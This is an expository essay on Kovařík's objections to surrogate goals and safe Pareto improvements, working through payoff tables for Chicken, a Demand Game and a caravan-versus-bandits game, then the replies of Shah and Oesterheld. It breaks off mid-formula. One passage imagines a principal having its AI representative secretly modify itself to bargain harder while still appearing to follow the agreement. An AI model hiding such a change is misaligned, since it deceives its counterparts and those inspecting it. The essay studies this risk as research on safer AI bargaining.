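# Kovařík's "Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals": the argument, the replies and later work

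## The proposal: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Vojtěch Kovařík published the report *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* in 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, funded the work. Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful. An agent adopts an extra goal that its makers do not value, so that anyone threatening the agent targets that goal instead of something the makers do value. Kovařík argues that this proposal and its formal version, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), work in some settings but fail in others, because agents who expect conflict to be harmless have a reason to bargain harder. Kovařík also argues that the players still have to bargain over which SPI to use.

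A threat here is a declared intention to harm someone unless they concede, where the threatener picks the harm because the target dislikes it. When a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint, the threat is to shoot the owner, which gains the robber nothing except leverage. Taking the wallet is not part of the threat, since the robber wants the wallet for its own sake.

### Why threateners carry out threats

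Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, because the target is harmed and the threatener gives something up to inflict that harm after the chance of a concession has gone. In the simplest models of a one-off threat, rational players therefore never follow through, and a target who knows this can ignore the threat. A 2019 research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation describes several ways threats can still become believable. The threatener may have built a reputation by carrying out earlier threats. They may also be willing to punish at a loss to themselves, as people do in experiments where they reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money, leaving both sides with nothing. Or they may have made a credible commitment, which gives others reason to believe that an agent will do what it has announced, by removing their own option of backing down.

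Commitments create a problem of their own, which the game of Chicken illustrates. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The payoff matrix below comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which gives Player 2 a third action, Concede. Each cell shows Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

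| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve | Player 2: Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Whatever Player 1 does, Player 2 gets more from swerving (1 or 3) than from conceding (0). Concede is therefore a strictly dominated strategy, and game theorists usually assume that nobody plays such strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Once Concede is removed, the game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise. In one, Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves; in the other, the roles are reversed. The matrix does not determine which one the players will reach, and if each expects the other to swerve, both dare and crash, getting −9 each.

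Suppose Player 1 can visibly lock the steering wheel. Player 2's best response is then to swerve. But Player 2 may also be able to lock its wheel, and may do so before seeing what Player 1 has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes a version of this in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each finds out about the other's demand too late to revise its own.

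Threats have the same difficulty. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's model, a threatener decides whether to commit to a threat while the target decides whether to commit to giving in. In one equilibrium, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In the other, the target stands firm and the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener expects the first equilibrium and the target expects the second, the threat is carried out, which neither wanted.

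### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named them a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice replaces her utility function $U$ (a numerical measure of how much she values each outcome) with $U' = U + V$, where $V$ gives great weight to preventing the creation of a pointless object, a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive. Kovařík's example is an agent that comes to hate being shot with a water gun and responds to one as it would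 to a real gun.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a business example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of driving Bob out. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

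The agent should give in to the new threat as often as it would have given in to the old one, so the proposal does not make it any harder to coerce, and Alice may still get her concession. The gain comes only when bargaining breaks down. Surrogate goals differ from a policy of never yielding, which makes threateners worse off. They also differ from buying Alice off with a fixed sum, which, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, would require Bob to estimate how she would otherwise have behaved.

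Baumann turns the point about bargaining power into a requirement, *threatener-neutrality*, that the change should leave threats against the agent exactly as attractive as before. If the change made threats less attractive, threateners would have a motive to punish agents for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, since that is all Alice cares about when she decides whether to modify herself. If the change made threats more attractive, it would give extortionists resources and encourage more extortion.

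Exact neutrality is hard to achieve. Threatening to cast platinum is legal, unlike threatening to kill, and the price of platinum changes. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) adds that a threatener may have private information about its own costs that makes the original goal the better target. The obvious remedy is to make the surrogate goal somewhat more attractive to threaten, but this weakens the agent's bargaining position. Later versions of the proposal generally accept a small concession of this sort, because a threatener who is indifferent between the two targets might still pick the original goal.

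Two further requirements are in tension. The surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's ordinary business, so Alice should not spend her days guarding against platinum spheres. Baumann suggests choosing something that hardly ever occurs, or having the goal switch on only when someone makes a threat. But the goal also has to be credible, and observers judge what an agent values largely by what it does. An agent that never acts to prevent spheres does not seem strongly averse to them. Baumann hopes that designers could build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly, so that the evidence would not have to come from behaviour.

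The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it because the modified agent would not want to stay as it is. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has the same reason as before to protect them with another surrogate, or to drop the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that she must also commit to keeping her new values. He concedes that it is unclear how to implement such a commitment, but he does not think the problem is insurmountable.

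### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the idea a general mathematical form in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, representatives play a game on behalf of principals, whose interests are at stake. Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and a desert between them where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own.

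| Aliceland \ Bobbesia | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country invades an unarmed one, so having an army strictly dominates not having one. Both countries arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken. Each side wants to demand while the other refrains, but if both demand, they fight a war and each gets −3.

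The bottom right corner contains the same game, except that when two unarmed countries both claim the desert, they have a diplomatic quarrel worth 1 to each. The parliaments therefore instruct their commissions both to leave the armies at home and to treat the quarrel as though it were worth −3.

| Default outcome | What the countries get | Outcome under the new instructions | Value the commissions act on | What the countries get |
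|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand (war) | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands, unarmed | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands, unarmed | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | Neither demands, unarmed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions have to act as if the harmless clash were as bad as the war for every outcome to be at least as good as the one it replaces. If they simply disarmed and played for the true payoffs, demanding would strictly dominate refraining (1 beats 0, and 2 beats 1), so both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country that would have won the desert without the arrangement, and so got 2, would be worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal that both sides adopt at once.

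Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise Bobbesia could wait for Aliceland to disarm and then invade. Each parliament can tell its commission to play the new game if the other side has given a matching instruction, and to demand with the army if it has not. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that both sides can give such instructions in equilibrium for any SPI, as long as default play gives each player at least the lowest payoff its opponents could force on it.

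### The definition and its two assumptions

Call the original game $\Gamma$ and the game in the new instructions $\Gamma^s$. Write $\Pi(\Gamma)$ for the outcome when the representatives play $\Gamma$, and $u$ for the principals' true payoffs. Then $\Gamma^s$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $\Gamma$ if

$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \geq u(\Pi(\Gamma)) \text{ with certainty,}$$

where the inequality must hold for every player. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. "Safe" means that this holds however the representatives would have played, and not just on average. Surrogate goals are a special case.

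Showing that a particular game meets the definition requires assumptions about how representatives behave, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two. The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated strategies, and that deleting those strategies from the game does not change what the representatives do. The second is that they play isomorphic games in matching ways. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, so that each player's payoffs in one game can be multiplied by a positive number and added to a constant to give that player's payoffs in the other. In the Demand Game, the first assumption allows the unarmed options to be deleted from the original game. The second then implies that representatives play the unarmed version in the way that matches how they would have played the original.

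Changes of scale matter for other games. For Chicken, Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an isomorphic game in which a payoff of $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$. Each driver now gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, the winner still gets 5, and the driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1. The players commit that if Player 1 wins, Player 2 will concede, for payoffs of 8 and 0, and Player 1 will hand over 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.

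Both assumptions are mild by the standards of game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that they have limits. Removing dominated strategies becomes doubtful if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The assumption about isomorphic games leaves out context. People often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and relabeling the options can change which one does. They reply that such context belongs in the description of the game.

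The parliaments could have avoided all this by estimating how the commissions would play and signing a treaty with a better expected outcome. The Demand Game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each country demands with its army a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in sixteen and each country averages 0.75, so an agreement that both refrain, worth 1 to each, would be better. The same pattern of play under the SPI also averages 1. But the parliaments delegated because they could not evaluate the game well, and there is no accepted method for predicting which of several equilibria players will reach, so the parliaments may have no sensible probabilities to use.

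Even players who have probabilities may disagree about them. If each driver in Chicken is confident that they will dare and the other will swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, and both will turn down a coin toss over who swerves, which is worth 3. They also have a motive to misreport, since a player who says they expect the favourable equilibrium is in effect announcing that they intend to dare. An SPI doesn't require the players to agree on probabilities, because every outcome that either player might expect is at least as good for both in the new game.

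### Two readings of an SPI

Kovařík distinguishes two ways to put an SPI into practice. In the first, the principal changes what the representative wants. The commission knows that it is playing the unarmed game, and it fears the diplomatic quarrel because its instructions or pay make the quarrel bad for it. In the second, the representative plays the original game as usual, and a prior agreement overrides its harmful actions afterwards. If the commission chooses to send the army, the country sends an unarmed leader instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda includes an idea closely related to the second approach, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would and, if talks fail, abide by the result of a simulated war.

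The two versions differ in what the representative has to know. An overridden representative can stay ignorant of which game it is in, so it has no reason to become bolder. Kovařík thinks this ignorance is much harder to arrange for a representative with altered goals. In both versions, though, the principals know that conflict has become less harmful when they decide whom to send and how stubborn that representative should be. The guarantee holds only if they decide as if SPIs did not exist, a requirement that Kovařík labels assumption A_SF.

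## The main objection: agents will bargain differently once they expect harmless conflict

Kovařík explains assumption A_SF with a story. Several principals have sent out representatives whom they can no longer influence and whose decisions will bind them. A Surrogate Fairy, whom nobody expected, then offers the principals a magical contract. If they all sign, she will replace certain bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. The principals have every reason to sign. The representatives chose their policies without anticipating the fairy, so her contract cannot have made them bolder.

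A_SF requires principals and representatives who do know about SPIs to behave in the same way, at least for strategic purposes, everywhere outside the game that the SPI covers. The two assumptions that Oesterheld and Conitzer make do not cover this, because they leave open how tough the representatives are to begin with. Write $\Pi$ for how representatives play in a world where nobody has heard of SPIs, and $\Pi'$ for how they play where SPIs are common. An SPI then guarantees that

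$$u(\Pi'(\Gamma^s)) \geq u(\Pi'(\Gamma)).$$

It does not guarantee that $u(\Pi'(\Gamma^s)) \geq u(\Pi(\Gamma))$, the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to introduce SPIs at all. Kovařík claims only that SPIs may do less good than a reader of Oesterheld and Conitzer would expect when A_SF fails, not that they are useless. Kovařík also grants that Oesterheld and Conitzer know that such an assumption is needed.

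### How policies could change

A principal might break A_SF deliberately. If it learned that SPIs are widespread, it could tell its AI representative to modify itself to bargain more aggressively and to leave no trace of the change. Other players who inspected the representative would find an agent that follows the SPI.

The change could also happen without any such plan. A principal who has given the SPI to all its representatives may begin to favour the tougher ones, perhaps without noticing, because their failures now do less harm. A principal with no preference offers only limited protection against this. If policies vary at random and the more successful ones spread, selection will favour toughness, either among the representatives or among the principals who employ them.

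The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. It points out in its agenda that an SPI that doesn't change any agent's demands may still do harm if the agents had already chosen higher demands because they expected the SPI to soften any conflict.

Oesterheld and colleagues faced a more immediate version of this problem when they gave surrogate goals to language models. A model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat might reason that no real harm will come to the user, and refuse where it would otherwise have given in. One of their methods therefore uses three separate prompts. The first asks the model whether the situation contains a surrogate threat, and the second asks it to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one. The third asks for a response to the rewritten version and need not mention surrogate goals. The representative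 therefore responds without knowing that the original threat was a surrogate, although whoever builds the system still knows how it works.

### The caravan game

Kovařík's main example is a game between a caravan and some bandits. The caravan's goods are worth $10, and each side normally spends $1 on food. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage for food and get 0, while the caravan gets 9. If they ambush it with weapons and it gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, so each gets −2.

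Kovařík then lets the bandits make an unarmed demand. If the caravan gives in, the goods stay intact and each side gets 4. If it refuses, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits get −1 because they bought food and gained nothing. The caravan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Caravan \ Bandits | Demand, armed | Leave alone | Demand, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in to armed demands only** | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
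| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
| **Give in always** | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Without the unarmed options, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the bandits demand and the caravan gives in. In the other, the caravan resists at least three fifths of the time, so the bandits stay away because an armed demand would not profit them on average. Kovařík takes the first as the default, since bandits who never ambush anyone would have little reason to be bandits.

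Under the SPI, the bandits leave their weapons at home whenever they would have made an armed demand, and the caravan responds as if they had brought them. Both sides' payoffs rise, from (3, 3) to (4, 4) if the caravan would have given in and from (−2, −2) to (9, −1) if it would have resisted.

This argument assumes that nobody would have used the unarmed options anyway. Strict dominance was enough to rule out such options in the Demand Game, but no action in the caravan game strictly dominates another. A caravan that always gives in does as well as one that gives in only to weapons if the bandits are armed or stay away, but gets 4 instead of 9 if they are unarmed. Always giving in is therefore only weakly dominated. Kovařík must use weak dominance to delete "Give in always" first, because demanding unarmed is the bandits' best action against a caravan that always gives in. After that deletion,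 demanding unarmed is worse for the bandits than leaving the caravan alone (−1 against 0).

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not rely on weak dominance because, in some games, the strategies that remain depend on the order in which one deletes the weakly dominated ones. A general rule that representatives never play weakly dominated strategies would therefore contradict itself. The order makes no difference in the caravan game, but giving in also weakly dominates resisting there, and if one deletes resisting too, there are no fights left for an SPI to prevent. So Kovařík's example needs a separate judgement that caravans would not normally surrender to unarmed strangers. That judgement is easy to accept, and the need for it hardly affects the main objection, which concerns what people do after the SPI is in place.

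### The meta-game

In the meta-game, the merchant who sends out the caravan and the leader of the bandits make their choices before the two groups meet. The merchant tells the caravan to give in or resist, and the leader decides whether the bandits will use the SPI. Kovařík assumes that the merchant is always willing to use the SPI and that the bandits always make some demand.

| Merchant \ Bandit leader | Refuse the SPI | Use the SPI |
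|---|---|---|
| **Instruct to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Instruct to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The leader gains 1 by using the SPI whatever the merchant does (4 instead of 3, or −1 instead of −2). A merchant who expects this will tell the caravan to resist, because resisting gives the merchant 9 instead of 4. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the caravan resists and the leader uses the SPI, with payoffs of (9, −1). Compared with the default of (3, 3), the merchant gains 6 and the bandits lose 4. If the caravan resists, both sides do better with the SPI than without it, when they would get (−2, −2), but without the SPI the merchant would not have told the caravan to resist.

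Not every bandit has to adopt the SPI for this to happen. Suppose that a share $e$ of bandits still come armed. Kovařík compares the two instructions in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who disputes that a caravan properly committed to the SPI could still receive the order to resist. Resisting pays better when

$$9(1-e) - 2e > 4(1-e) + 3e.$$

The left side is $9 - 11e$ and the right side is $4 - e$, so the condition reduces to $e < 1/2$. Once more than half of the bandits use the SPI, merchants do better by telling their caravans to resist everyone.

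### Leaving the game

With a payoff of −1, the bandits would be better off doing something else. Kovařík lets either side withdraw and considers two versions of the story. In one, bandits who give up become farmers and earn 1, while the caravans travel undisturbed. In the other, the people demanding payment are rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters, so a caravan that sets out after they have gone gets −1. Each of the last two columns of the table covers one version.

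| Merchant \ Bandits or rangers | Refuse the SPI | Use the SPI | Bandits become farmers | Rangers withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruct to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Instruct to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Stay home** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Bandits who expect resistance prefer farming, and the result is (9, 1). Kovařík considers this desirable, since trade continues and nobody robs anyone. But the bandits now get 1 instead of 3, so the change is *threatener-hostile* in Baumann's terms and invites punishment.

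The rangers also expect the caravan to refuse payment, so they withdraw. The merchant then stays home, getting 0, while the rangers get 1. Before the SPI existed, paying the rangers was an equilibrium. Each side got 3, whereas a merchant who refused would have got −2 and rangers who left would have got 1. The SPI removes that equilibrium and leaves both sides worse off. Kovařík suggests that an investor deciding whether to build a bridge could be in the same position as the rangers.

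The rangers would be safer if they refused the SPI. But in a single round with simultaneous choices, they have no reason to refuse, because using the SPI earns them 1 more than refusing it whenever the merchant sends a caravan. Whether they can do better depends on what the two sides can see and how often they meet.

### Four settings

Kovařík looks at the original bandits, with farming available, under several different conditions.

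| Setting | Likely result | Merchant, bandits |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting between rational players | Merchant would resist; bandits farm | 9, 1 |
| Large populations in which successful strategies spread | Mostly the same, but not fully stable | About 9, 1 |
| Endless repetition | Many equilibria, including one where both use the SPI and the caravan gives in | 4, 4 in that equilibrium |
| Bandits visibly commit first | Bandits refuse the SPI; caravan gives in | 3, 3 |

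Kovařík imagines populations of merchants and bandit groups, each with a fixed strategy, who meet in random pairs. After each round, each strategy's share grows in proportion to the exponential of its payoff. Bandits who use the SPI displace those who refuse it. Merchants who resist then displace those who give in, and finally the bandits turn to farming. Kovařík concludes that this last state is the only evolutionarily stable one.

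The sequence is right, but the conclusion is too strong. This equilibrium is not strict, meaning that some players can switch alone without ending up worse off. Once all the bandits are farming, merchants earn 9 whichever instruction they give, so selection no longer removes the merchants who would give in, and their share, $g$, can rise by chance. An unarmed demand then earns $4g - (1-g) = 5g - 1$ on average, which is more than the 1 from farming once $g$ exceeds 2/5. Bandits then do better by returning, but this makes resisting profitable again, and they are driven back to their farms. In the smaller meta-game, where farming is impossible, resisting and using the SPI is a strict equilibrium and Kovařík's claim holds. Neither version protects the peaceful exchange worth (4, 4), so the objection still holds.

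If the two sides meet forever and care only about their average payoff, the bandits can protect the good outcome by promising to use the SPI as long as the merchant gives in, and to return to armed demands after any resistance. A merchant who resists gains 5 once (9 instead of 4) and then loses 1 in every later round, because giving in to armed bandits is worth only 3. Kovařík's players don't discount later rounds. If they did, a permanent punishment would deter the merchant only if each round counted at least five sixths as much as the one before. Even patient players can settle into other equilibria that are worse for one side, so repetition makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

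Bandits who can commit first will refuse the SPI. If the merchant sees them commit to armed demands, the caravan gives in and the bandits get 3. If it sees them commit to the SPI, it resists and they get −1. Kovařík extends this to merchants who can predict the bandits perfectly, and to "translucent" bandits, who might be found out if they secretly switch to the SPI. In the translucent case, however, refusing the SPI is better only if the merchant would discover the switch with a probability $q$ above 1/5, because the bandits expect $4(1-q) - q = 4 - 5q$ from switching. Below that, they are tempted to switch, and the caravan has to take this into account. Where commitment does work, the SPI goes unused and nobody is worse off than in the default.

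### Could an SPI cause real fights?

In these four settings, the bandits lose income, trade stops, or the SPI goes unused, but no caravan ends up fighting armed bandits. The bandits' lost income is a much smaller problem than the one surrogate goals address. Kovařík leaves open whether introducing an SPI could lead to more real threats being carried out.

The threshold of one half suggests how it could, at least for a time. Suppose 60% of bandits have adopted the SPI and 40% still carry weapons. Merchants average 4.6 if their caravans resist and 3.6 if they give in, so they choose resistance, and 40% of demands end in a real fight. Before the SPI there were no real fights, because every caravan gave in. This isn't an equilibrium, since each armed group would gain by adopting the SPI, but some groups might be slow to learn about it or unable to make the necessary commitment. The Center on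 Long-Term Risk is similarly concerned that if an AI system raises its demands because it expects to rely on an SPI, it is more likely to end up in conflict with others that will not use one.

The speed of the merchants' response matters. Merchants who calculate their best policy would start resisting as soon as the share of armed bandits fell below half, when many bandits were still armed. In Kovařík's model of gradual selection, resisting merchants become rarer while most bandits are armed, and become more common again only as armed bandits disappear. If few merchants resist at the start, few real fights occur during the transition.

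### Protecting the surrogate goal and compensating threateners

Kovařík treats several other objections as special cases or close relatives of the main one. One is that an agent may waste resources on protecting its surrogate goal and become less competitive. For example, an agent that fears water guns as much as real ones might campaign to ban water guns. Kovařík thinks that better design could prevent this. The agent could fear a water gun only when the person holding it has also signed up to the SPI, so it would have no reason to fear children playing with water guns at a swimming pool. The problem may not arise if an agreement overrides the representative's harmful actions.

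Baumann's idea of a goal that switches on only under threat works similarly, but the agent must be able to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann expects to be difficult. Baumann also notes that some wasted effort might be useful because it would make the surrogate goal more credible.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured this side effect in language models whose surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, and compared the models' choices with and without the surrogate goal. Using three separate prompts changed the probability of acting to save the money by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning, or extra training on examples, changed it by about 9%. A simple instruction with no room to reason before answering changed it by more than 10%, which the researchers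 consider unacceptable for most uses. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, but the results support Kovařík's guess that the amount of waste depends on the design.

The remaining objection is that an SPI may not stay threatener-neutral once policies adapt, as the caravan game shows. In the fairy story it is neutral by definition, since everyone keeps the same policy. Kovařík suggests side-payments to whoever loses, but admits that the details are unclear. In the version with farming, the merchant gains 6 and the bandits lose 2, so a payment of 2 would restore the bandits' original income and leave the merchant with 7. But paying people to stop being bandits gives others a reason to become bandits. The right amount is also hard to know when threateners have private information about their own costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann,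 2019) develops a quantitative model of this problem.

Kovařík also suggests that agents commit not to change their policies for a certain period. If merchants fixed the instruction to give in for a whole season, bandits could safely leave their weapons at home, and each side would get 4. But a merchant who expected the SPI would order resistance before the period began. The commitment therefore helps only if merchants chose their policies before they expected the SPI, or if they can somehow commit to choosing as though it were not coming.

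## Replies: can an agent commit to bargain as if nothing had changed?

Rohin Shah and Caspar Oesterheld replied to Kovařík in the comments under the 2021 report. Neither denies that merchants who expect harmless conflict have a reason to bargain harder. The dispute is about whether a merchant can credibly promise not to act on that reason.

### One side acting alone

Kovařík presents an SPI as a contract between the two sides, but Shah thinks the most useful version needs only one of them. The caravan can announce that anyone shot with a Nerf gun will play dead until the robbery is over, and that it will resist Nerf guns exactly as often as real ones. Bandits who would rather not kill anyone, or who find Nerf guns cheaper, can then switch. If they keep their real guns, the caravan is no worse off. Shah expects this to remain attractive when the two sides meet repeatedly. It should also work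 when bandits can partly see the caravan's policy, since that makes the promise easier to believe.

Another commenter points out that bandits may attack more often if threats are cheaper, so the caravan might require a toy-gun attack to cost them almost as much as a real one. Kovařík and Shah agree, though Shah would keep toy guns slightly cheaper so that the bandits have a reason to use them.

Kovařík accepts that a commitment by one side can be useful, but thinks the main objection still stands, because the caravan gains by becoming more stubborn once the bandits carry toy guns. The outcome depends on which side settles its policy first. If the caravan does, it can make itself stubborn, and the bandits do best with toy guns. If the bandits first settle on real guns, the caravan does best by staying willing to pay. But if each side believes it is moving first, the caravan resists, the bandits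 bring real guns, and people get shot. An SPI could therefore cause real fights even if everyone fully understands it.

### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Shah replies that the commitment should rule out becoming tougher later, and that the caravan should then keep to it. Shah considers an AI that would modify itself to resist more badly designed, and says anyone who wants to use SPIs should build a different one. Shah compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but players who take only the closed box usually get the $1 million.

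Decision theorists disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, names causal and evidential decision theory as the main contenders. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking one. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a one-boxer faces much the same temptation as a merchant dealing with bandits who have disarmed. Shah asks whether Kovařík would object to one-boxing too, since a one-boxer would gain by switching to two-boxing at the last moment.

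Kovařík agrees that a one-boxer should not switch to two-boxing. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards one-boxers because it can identify them. Bandits may be able to verify that a caravan has adopted the SPI, but Kovařík doubts that they can tell whether it is also more stubborn than it would have been if nobody had invented SPIs.

Kovařík worries about a case in which many people and institutions use AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly, so that selection favours the more aggressive systems. Shah was thinking of a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so powerful that nobody on Earth could oppose it. This AI would pursue humanity's values and might have to bargain with distant civilisations that it could never meet. It would have no rivals on Earth to push it towards aggression, and Kovařík grants that the commitment is more realistic there, but adds that such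 an AI might come up with SPIs by itself, which would make people's work on them now less valuable.

For the competitive case, Shah suggests relying on reputation. If one merchant is known for using the SPI, bandits will threaten that merchant with toy guns and everyone else with real ones. The merchant using the SPI will then outcompete the others, unless bandits attack that merchant much more often. Kovařík replies that a caravan chooses separately whether to accept the SPI and whether to give in. Every merchant will want to be known for accepting toy guns. Once most bandits use them, merchants will also want their caravans to resist.

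### Two different promises

After Kovařík set out the calculation behind the threshold of one half, Shah realised they had been discussing different promises. Kovařík's caravan promises to answer unarmed demands as it answers armed ones. Shah's caravan promises to work out how it would respond if armed demands were the only kind, and to respond to unarmed demands that way. The table compares three possible orders, assuming that caravans gave in before SPIs existed.

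| Merchant's order | Answers armed and unarmed demands alike? | Answers as if only armed demands existed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in to both** | Yes | Yes |
| **Resist both** | Yes | No |
| **Give in to armed demands only** | No | No |

Shah thinks bandits should disarm only for caravans that make the stronger promise, because otherwise disarming leaves them worse off. This is right if keeping their weapons would change the merchant's order, since the bandits would then get 3 instead of −1. But if the caravan already has orders to resist, the bandits get −1 unarmed and −2 armed, so they still prefer to disarm. Bandits can hold out for the stronger promise only if merchants can see or predict that they are doing so.

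Kovařík agreed with Shah's account of the difference, and the exchange on this point ended there. Kovařík understood how a caravan could promise to treat both demands alike, but had "no clue" how it could make Shah's promise, because a world without unarmed demands might have had a very different history, and it may not even be clear who "you" would be in it.

Even when the bandits can make only armed demands, the caravan game has some equilibria in which the caravan resists and others in which it doesn't. A merchant could therefore claim that the caravan would have resisted anyway, and the bandits could not refute this by analysing the game. They would need evidence of how caravans behaved before anyone expected an SPI.

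### Cases where the requirement may be realistic

Oesterheld replied that the people behind surrogate goals already knew about this requirement, and that any of their existing examples could have illustrated it. Kovařík then added a note that the objections were not meant to be new. Oesterheld also considers the requirement less unrealistic than Kovařík does, but concedes that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* devotes little space to when it is met.

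In one difficult case, someone plans to wait twenty years and then hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal. Meanwhile, they may make other decisions, such as how to train their AI systems, with that protection in mind. An agent that modifies itself immediately avoids this problem because the new goal guides all its later decisions. The problem is also smaller if the SPI covers one isolated interaction that the principal leaves entirely to a representative, because then only the representative has to act as it would in a world without SPIs.

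In Oesterheld's most concrete example, two people send lawyers to negotiate for them. Both clients sign a contract to pay their lawyers only according to the payoffs in the modified game. In the Demand Game, a lawyer would then lose as much from the harmless quarrel as from a war, even if the lawyer knows that the clients don't mind the quarrel. A client may beg a lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore this.

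The contract does not control which lawyer the client hires. Oesterheld acknowledges that the SPI might lead a client to choose a more aggressive one, but thinks that many people would use their regular lawyer and that aggressiveness is hard to judge. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking hawkish lawyers than they realise. The profession may also already select for hawkishness because people already use something like SPIs. Kovařík thinks the example is most likely to work for one-off events, where there has been less opportunity for such selection. Oesterheld's point about judging aggressiveness applies less to AI systems, since an owner can test several of them in many practice negotiations before choosing one.

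### Participation and foreknowledge

The Center on Long-Term Risk took up the same problem in April 2026, in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others will agree to an SPI with it. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had its counterpart not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. A footnote to the second definition cites both Kovařík's section on the main objection and Oesterheld's remark about the next twenty years.

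Suppose an agent expects its counterpart to use the SPI and so demands 60% of a resource. It sticks to 60% whether or not the counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%. It therefore violates foreknowledge independence.

To state this formally, let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s original program, meaning its rule for bargaining, and let $f$ be the SPI, which turns the agents' programs $p$ into new ones. Write $d$ for the demands that a program makes. Both conditions require that the SPI itself leaves demands alone:

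$$d(f(p)_i) = d(p_i).$$

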